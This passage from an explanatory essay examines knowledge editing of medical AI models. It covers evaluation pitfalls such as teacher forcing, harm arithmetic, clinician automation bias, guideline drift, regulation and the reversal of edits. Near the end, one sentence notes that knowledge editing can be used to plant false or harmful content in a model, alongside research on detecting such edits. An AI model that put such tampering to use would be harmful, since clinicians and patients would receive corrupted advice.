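The more likely explanation for the gap in reliability is the way each team scored the answers. Zhu and colleagues let the model write freely, while many editing studies use teacher forcing. As *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains, the evaluator then runs the model just once, with the correct answer attached to the question, and checks its prediction at every position:

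teacher-forced score = average over j of 1{ most likely token after (I, q, y*₁ … y*ⱼ₋₁) is y*ⱼ }

Suppose the desired answer is "pleural effusion", and treat each word as one token. A model that would write "pulmonary nodule" gets the first word wrong, but teacher forcing then supplies "pleural", and "effusion" is the obvious next word. The model scores 50% for a wrong diagnosis. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) makes free generation a core measure for this reason, and notes that methods which change the weights aggressively often do well under teacher forcing and much worse without it.

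*The Mirage of Model Editing* measured the difference on text models. When its researchers corrected real mistakes in Llama-2-7B, six editing methods succeeded only 38.5% of the time on average under realistic scoring. Earlier papers had reported about 96.8%. The researchers then changed one feature of the scoring at a time, using 3,000 questions and Llama-3-8B:

| Scoring | Fine-tuning | ROME | WISE | GRACE |
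|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone, teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| With an instruction before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 83.8% | 41.2% |
| And the model writes its own answer | 80.0% | 85.1% | 59.2% | 3.6% |
| And a language model judges the answer as a whole | 75.1% | 78.3% | 48.2% | 0.3% |
| And the answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 10.8% | 0.0% |

Scores for every method except GRACE fell most in the last row, where the evaluator stopped cutting each answer off at the length of the correct one. That cutoff had hidden anything the model generated afterward. Edited models often kept repeating the answer or added something false. A clinical equivalent would be a model that answers "Yes" and then describes a healthy lung. When the question came without an instruction, letting the model write freely did not by itself lower fine-tuning's score, but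 letting the answer run on cut it from 100% to 20.2%.

With the same edits to the same model, the complete change of scoring lowered MEND's success rate from 94.2% to 33.3% on Llama-2-7B and from 90.3% to 54.4% on Mistral-7B. The drop on Llama-2-7B is nearly as large as the gap between MedMKEB and M3Bench.

### How MedMKEB scored its answers

Teacher forcing can explain the gap only if MedMKEB used it, and Xu and colleagues do not say whether it did. Their formula counts an answer as correct only if the whole answer matches, but they used the EasyEdit library, whose original evaluation was token-level teacher forcing, according to its news page. The library added free generation as an alternative in March 2025, five months before MedMKEB appeared, so Xu and colleagues could have used either.

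MedMKEB has 2,497 test edits. If each one either passes or fails, the average score can be 100% or 99.96%, but nothing in between. Xu and colleagues report 99.97% for MEND on HuatuoGPT-Vision, so some answers must have received partial credit, unless the average covers more than the 2,497 test edits. EasyEdit's original token-by-token scoring, which uses teacher forcing, gives partial credit, so the MedMKEB evaluation probably, though not certainly, used teacher forcing too.

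Free generation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and something probably went wrong with MEND itself as well. Many of M3Bench's answers are a plain "Yes" or "No", so there are no earlier words for an evaluator to supply. LoRA and BalancEdit also scored 1.00 on LLaVA-Med under M3Bench's scoring, so free generation doesn't prevent an edit from succeeding.

The two teams trained MEND very differently. Xu and colleagues trained its second network for up to 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Zhu and colleagues made one pass through their training edits at a rate of 0.05, 50,000 times as high. If both figures refer to the same part of MEND, a rate that high could easily have left the network poorly trained. But MEND scored 0.55 and 0.56 on the two general-purpose models in M3Bench, so it can't have failed completely. The teams also edited different releases of LLaVA-Med.

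### False targets and real mistakes

MedMKEB replaces right answers with wrong ones, while M3Bench corrects real mistakes. If real mistakes are harder to correct, as the research cited by Hase and colleagues found, this would lower M3Bench's scores too.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* used both kinds of edit, so its results allow a rough estimate of the difference between them. Under the old scoring, methods averaged 96.5% on false facts and 95.6% on real mistakes. Under realistic scoring, they averaged 55.7% and 38.9%, a gap of about 17 points. Part of that gap may come from the questions, which were from different datasets. With Llama-2-7B, MEND did worse on real mistakes than on false facts (33.3% compared with 47.8%), but with Mistral-7B it did better on real mistakes (54.4% compared with 43.1%).

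The kind of target thus seems to matter much less than the scoring method, which lowered the result by 57 points on the same real mistakes. For LLaVA-Med, scoring is the best explanation of the gap, and MEND's training is the strongest alternative. A fairly small experiment could distinguish between them by training MEND once on one release of LLaVA-Med, making the same edits, and scoring the answers both ways.

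## Why clinical use demands more of an edit

Better scoring can show how often an edit succeeds, but a hospital also needs to know how much harm the failures could do. The case for a stricter standard in medicine has four premises: a wrong answer can harm a patient, clinicians may follow it, an edit can cause errors in cases that nobody checks, and a hospital that edits its model once will probably have to do so again because medical knowledge keeps changing.

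### Wrong answers and harm

Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, tested five medical vision-language models on the chest X-rays of 478 emergency patients in Seoul. Three chest radiologists rated the models' reports alongside the hospital's own, without knowing which was which. The table shows how often the radiologists found an unacceptable, clinically significant miss.

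| Source of the report | Ratings with such a miss |
|---|---|
| AIRead (commercial) | 5.3% |
| The hospital's radiologists | 13.9% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% |

CT scans from the same day showed fluid around the lungs of 202 patients. MedGemma, the most sensitive of the five models to this finding, reported it in 145 of them, and Lingshu in only 43.

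A fair objection is that doctors miss things too, and AIRead did better than they did. That result calls for some caution, because two of the researchers work for the company that makes AIRead, and a doctors' strike had increased the radiologists' workload for part of the study. Still, a hospital should compare an edited model with the readers and models it has, rather than with a perfect model.

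A missed finding harms a patient only if it affects their care. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) looked at harm more directly, using written cases drawn from real requests that doctors had sent to specialists. Other specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Across 20 language models and four clinical search tools, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases if applied directly. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, where the model left out something the patient needed.

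The researchers also scored a policy of doing nothing, which carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, so even the worst model was safer than no action. These are estimates of potential harm from text cases, and the study didn't track injuries to patients. Still, they suggest that an edit to an image model needs especially careful checking if it makes "No" more likely, because the counterpart of an omission is a finding the model fails to mention.

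### Whether clinicians follow wrong advice

A wrong answer matters more when clinicians miss it. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system and discount evidence against it, makes clinicians less likely to catch the error.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, studied ten readers from the breast screening programme of Britain's NHS, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. For cancers the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second.

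False alarms had the opposite effect and were much less dangerous than cancers the system missed, at least for these readers. On cases without cancer that the system had marked as suspicious, the readers' specificity (the share they correctly cleared) rose from 21% to 39%. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers marked as suspicious without the AI. Only two did so with the AI, although it displayed three false prompts.

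Less experienced readers may be worse at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of invented breast cases, with right or wrong estimates of cancer risk. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product.

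| What the readers got right | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Mammogram category, with right advice and then wrong advice | 79.7% → 19.8% | 82.3% → 45.5% |
| Management of breast cases, with right advice and then wrong advice | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Recognising a brain scan as unremarkable, without AI and then with a false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

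Experience helped in all three studies, but in the mammogram experiment even very experienced readers lost more than a third of their accuracy.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often clinicians go wrong in practice. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 mammograms that Taib and colleagues used, because they had added difficult cases. The readers also always read the mammograms without AI first. The effect can be much smaller. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

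Clinicians can also trust AI too little. In the NOHARM study's randomised trial, 101 doctors did better with AI help than without it but often left out useful advice the AI had given them. Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites a study, published in the same journal a week after the mammography results, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

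Vision-language models add the problem that they can explain a wrong answer fluently. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which had seen the same images. When GPT-4 was wrong, these were the shares of cases in which the radiologists gave its diagnosis:

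| Form of the advice | Gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | 63–80% |

Some of these radiologists would have made the same mistake unaided, so the figures overstate the influence of the advice. Step-by-step reasoning also raised overall accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working alone. But in a study of 100 chest cases, reported in AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*, a better-quality rationale raised by 71% the odds that readers would accept a wrong suggestion. In one case, four of five readers accepted the wrong type of tumour after reading a persuasive argument for it.

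Another difficulty is that an edit changes a system clinicians already trust. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) cites an editorial in which the breast radiologist Paola Clauser warned that experienced readers used to good AI performance might overlook changes after a software update. An edit is such an update, and users could easily miss it. A radiologist who has seen the model answer correctly about enlarged hearts for a year has no reason to doubt it the day after someone corrects an answer about fluid.

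### Errors in cases nobody checks

Zhu and colleagues found that edits to medical models often turned right answers wrong, even in questions about other findings. A small random check can easily miss such errors. Suppose an edit breaks 2% of the answers that used to be right. The probability that a check of n such answers finds nothing wrong is:

p(no errors found) = 0.98ⁿ

A hospital that checks 50 answers has a 36% chance of missing the damage, so about one hospital in three would conclude that the edit had done none. Reducing that chance to below 5% takes about 150 answers.

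A 2% loss may sound acceptable, but its importance depends on how many right answers there are to lose. Suppose that in some period a model would give 100 wrong answers of the kind the edit addresses and 8,000 right answers to other questions. The edit repairs 60 of the wrong ones and breaks 2% of the right ones:

change in errors = (0.02 × 8,000) − (0.60 × 100) = 160 − 60 = +100

With a fix rate of 60% and a locality of 98%, the edit doubles the number of errors from 100 to 200, because it fixes 60 but breaks 160 of the 8,000 right answers. To avoid increasing the total, it could break at most 60, or 0.75%. Many of M3Bench's locality scores imply far higher losses, but its tests concentrate on cases close to the edit, so the average loss over a hospital's ordinary questions may be lower.

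The limit is even stricter for rare diseases. If the model would miss only five cases in the same period, an edit with a 60% fix rate corrects three of them, so it can break no more than three of the 8,000 right answers, or 0.0375%. Missed rare diseases are among the mistakes that researchers most expect editing to correct.

Testing such limits takes many cases. If a random sample of n answers contains no new errors, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate of new errors is below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.75% therefore takes about 400 answers with no new errors, and showing that it is below 0.0375% takes about 8,000.

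### Weighing errors by severity

So far the arithmetic treats every error alike, but a missed collapsed lung is worse than a misnamed scan type. An edit reduces total harm if:

(errors repaired × their average severity) > (errors caused × their average severity)

If an edit repairs 60 errors and introduces 160 new ones, the repaired errors must be at least 2.7 times as severe on average as the new ones for the edit to reduce the total severity of errors. Suppose all 60 repairs correct missed collapsed lungs, each with a severity of 10, and a minor error has a severity of 1. These weights are invented, though the NOHARM benchmark also gives more weight to more severe errors.

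| New errors | Harm removed | Harm added | Worth making? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 minor | 600 | 160 | Yes |
| 16 severe, 144 minor | 600 | 304 | Yes |
| 64 severe, 96 minor | 600 | 736 | No |

The edit is worth making if no more than 48 of the 160 new errors are severe. An edit can therefore be worth making even if it increases the number of errors. A hospital can't decide this from a locality score, because the score weights every broken answer equally.

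The calculation should also include the chance that somebody notices the error. Before the edit, the hospital knows about the mistake and can warn its staff. Suppose the warning helps them catch half of the missed collapsed lungs, but they catch only a fifth of the new errors because nobody has warned them about those. The edit then prevents 300 units of harm instead of 600, because staff would have caught the other half of the missed collapsed lungs without it, and 80% of the harm it adds reaches patients. The hospital can therefore accept at most 23 severe new errors instead of 48.

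A gate can reduce the number of new errors. If a gated edit activates on only 400 of the 8,000 questions and breaks 10% of those answers, it causes 40 new errors, fewer than the 60 it repairs. This assumes the gate still activates for the patients who need the correction.

Before making an edit, a hospital can estimate the frequency of a mistake from its own records and the flip rate from a test set, even if it can't know the exact numbers. Clinicians can also agree on severity more closely than one might expect. The specialists who rated actions for NOHARM gave closely matching scores to 95.5% of those that were clearly appropriate or inappropriate.

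### When medical knowledge changes

A correction that is right today may be wrong in a few years. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of intensive blood-sugar control for critically ill patients, which doctors thought beneficial until a large trial found that it increased deaths.

To test how models handle such changes, they took 195 current recommendations, mainly about HIV and diabetes, and wrote an outdated version of each. They turned these into 4,290 patient scenarios and asked the models whether the advice in each was right. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of the current advice but rejected only 39.5% of the outdated advice. Qwen2.5-72B endorsed 92% and rejected 27.8%. A smaller model, Ministral-8B, rejected 80% of the outdated advice.

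The results show a gap in how researchers usually test edits. A model can pass a reliability test by giving the new recommendation and still approve the old one when a doctor proposes it. To pass, an edit that updates a guideline should make the model both give the new recommendation and reject the old one. The results don't prove that these models had learned outdated medicine, because the researchers invented the old recommendations and the models may tend to agree with whatever advice they read.

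*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 721 questions, written by a language model, about real changes between versions of published guidelines. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1% of the time. For MedGemma-27B, the figures were 53.7% and 15.6%, and it answered that it didn't know another 24.4% of the time. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sharp drop at the date when a model's training data ended. A model can therefore need an update even for a guideline that appeared before that date.

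*Facts Fade Fast* compared models' answers with both the old and the new accepted answers to 512 medical questions. Llama 3.3 favoured the new answers most, but scored only 7.4 points higher on them than on the old ones.

An edit sometimes needs to keep the old fact alongside the new one, because doctors still need old rules to interpret old records, as in the lung cancer staging example. When Guan and colleagues asked about an earlier guideline by its year, the models' accuracy was only 25% to 54% of their accuracy on current guidelines.

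The main weakness of this premise is that all three studies used text questions, and a new guideline rarely changes what a disease looks like on a scan. Drift still matters for relational facts, because edits to them will need replacing, and side effects tend to grow as edits accumulate.

### Who decides that a correction is right

The harm calculation assumes that the correction is true. In practice, the correction would probably come from a clinician who disagrees with the model and who may know something that isn't in the model's input.

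In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined this problem in written notes. They work at or with Abridge, a company whose software drafts notes from conversations between doctors and patients. Using data from 30,000 of these conversations, they estimate that more than 45% of the notes clinicians edited had at least one change that the model's input didn't support. Such a change might come from a new laboratory result or an unrecorded conversation, and it may well be true, but a model that learns to produce it from the original input learns to make things up.

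Because real edits are confidential, the team simulated edits using a public collection of hospital records. GPT-5.5 revised drafts of discharge summaries to match what the clinicians had written. The researchers then used LoRA to fine-tune three small models on the revised drafts. They measured how well the medical terms in new summaries matched those in the clinicians' own, and how accurate the new summaries were on a scale from 1 to 5, judged against the patient's earlier notes.

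| Model | Match with clinicians' terms, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.229 → 0.359 | 2.32 → 2.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.253 → 0.380 | 3.39 → 1.94 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.290 → 0.363 | 2.92 → 1.95 |

Models trained on every correction wrote more like clinicians but included more unsupported content. When the researchers removed the unsupported corrections before training, the models kept much of the improvement and largely avoided the increase in unsupported content. Nurse practitioners found the original model's summaries better supported than those of the model trained on all corrections for eight of ten hospital stays. They found the summaries of the model trained on the filtered corrections at least as well supported as the original's for nine of the ten.

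That effect came from training on thousands of simulated edits to text, so a single knowledge edit might not produce it. But the same mistake is easy to make with images, such as when a clinician corrects the answer about an ambiguous X-ray because of an ultrasound. Someone should check that the image itself supports the new answer before editing the model.

The clinician can also be wrong. In Seoul, radiologists reviewing their colleagues' reports found an unacceptable, significant miss in 13.9% of ratings. A second reader or a better test, such as a CT scan, could catch many of these errors before they become edits. Some corrections are only a matter of style. The system that Jeong and colleagues used to separate personal preferences from general improvements agreed with clinicians just 52% of the time, so this distinction is hard to automate.

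An edit for clinical use also needs approval from both a radiologist and the model's developer. The radiologist can judge whether an X-ray shows fluid, but usually can't predict which other answers the edit will change. The developer can test for these side effects, but may not know whether the radiologist is right.

### How regulators treat a changed model

Neither US nor EU law has a separate category for knowledge editing. Both regulate medical software according to its intended purpose, and changes to it according to whether they could affect its safety or performance.

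In the United States, the manufacturer of a medical device that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared normally needs a new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has allowed an exception for changes that the FDA approved in advance as part of a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's final guidance on such plans for AI, from December 2024, asks for three things:

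- A description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, with criteria that each change must meet.
- An assessment of their benefits and risks, including how they might affect one another.

The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use. This doesn't fit knowledge editing perfectly, because nobody can list future mistakes in advance. A manufacturer could perhaps define a narrow type of correction, such as missed fluid on chest X-rays, and commit to one editing method and a fixed set of tests. A plan to correct "any error that users report" would be much harder to justify, since the FDA expects specific changes that the manufacturer can verify.

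The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system undergoes a "substantial modification". This is a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment, as most diagnostic software does under EU medical device law. These duties will apply to medical devices from August 2027 at the earliest, and the European Commission proposed a further delay in November 2025.

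EU medical device law already applies, and it generally requires manufacturers to get approval from an outside reviewer, called a notified body, for changes that could affect an approved device's safety or performance. A hospital that makes its own edits could take on the manufacturer's obligations under that law if the edits may affect the device's compliance. The AI Act has a similar rule for anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system.

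On this basis, a single weight edit, an adapter and an updated document store would all raise the same legal question, though the answer may differ. A weight edit that changes very few numbers is still more than a minor change if it can alter answers about other patients. An adapter raises the same concern, although its separate file makes it easier to identify and test as a version. A document store is the easiest to plan for, because a manufacturer can describe in advance which official guidelines the system will use and how it will test each new edition. A hospital that adds its own documents without such a plan could change the system's advice as much as an edit would.

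Text about one patient, such as an ultrasound result, is an input to the model, so it doesn't change the device itself.

### Records, re-testing and reversal

Hall reports that, for ordinary software updates, Clauser advised regularly testing AI systems on a separate set of cases that represents each institution's patients. For edits, this set should include images that closely resemble the corrected one but need a different answer, as well as a random sample of everyday questions. Some cases must also be withheld from the developer. When the NOHARM researchers fine-tuned a version of MedGemma on their published cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the ones they had kept private.

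The record of each edit should include the original case, the reason for the correction, the people who approved it, the date it took effect and the test results. The hospital also needs to know which version of the model answered each question. If an edit is later found to be wrong, removing it will prevent further errors but won't help patients who have already received a wrong answer, and the hospital can find those patients only if it kept these records.

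Reversal is simple if someone saved the original weights and has made no later edits. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, studied what is possible if nobody did. They worked mainly with ROME, which adds a rank-one change to one grid of weights. Any grid M can be written as a sum of rank-one grids, in order of size:

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on become steadily smaller. A ROME edit has to push the new answer strongly, so Youssef and colleagues expected to find most of it in the first few terms. They removed the first k terms and checked whether the model's next word matched its output before the edit. These are the best results for 310 edits:

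| Model | Terms removed | Original output restored | Edited output remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 11 | 94.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-J | 14 | 80.0% | 2.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15 | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 62.9% | 26.1% |

The method worked much less well on the newer Qwen2.5 than on GPT2-XL, and it removes parts of the grid that had nothing to do with the edit. In GPT-J and Llama-3, the edited answer usually disappeared, but in one case in five the original answer didn't come back. Someone without the original model couldn't tell directly how many terms to remove. All of these models were text-only. A hospital that keeps a copy of its original weights avoids the problem.

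Using 600 edited grids as training examples, the team could also work out an edit's new answer from the edited weights alone, with 99% accuracy for GPT2-XL and 91% for Qwen2.5. This could help an investigator who receives a model with no record of its edits. Such methods also matter for security, because people can use knowledge editing to put false or harmful content into a model.

### The risks of not editing

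The alternatives to editing should meet these demands too. Retraining can change any of the model's answers, and the discharge summaries show that training on clinicians' corrections can make a model less accurate. A hospital should test a retrained model at least as thoroughly as an edited one.

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it can also fail. In the study of outdated advice by Wu, Xu and colleagues, supplying current guidelines made all the tested models better at endorsing current advice, but made Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B worse at rejecting the old advice. The share of cases in which Llama-3-8B contradicted itself rose from 45% to 70%. Combining retrieval with additional training to prefer current advice reduced that share to 26%. Guan and colleagues found that giving models search tools changed their results by between −3.2% and +14.1%. However, the four clinical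 search tools had the lowest rates of severe errors in NOHARM, so a well-built retrieval system may be the safest choice for facts that guidelines state in words.

Leaving a known error in place also harms patients. For example, the model might miss 100 collapsed lungs while a hospital spends months testing an edit. A strict standard for permanent edits is easier to defend if the hospital acts on the error in the meantime. It could warn its staff, or stop showing the model's answer to that one question and send those X-rays to a radiologist first. Blocking the answer also removes the correct ones, and it requires an available radiologist. If no radiologist is available, a gated edit with an expiry date may be the better temporary measure, even if testing is incomplete.
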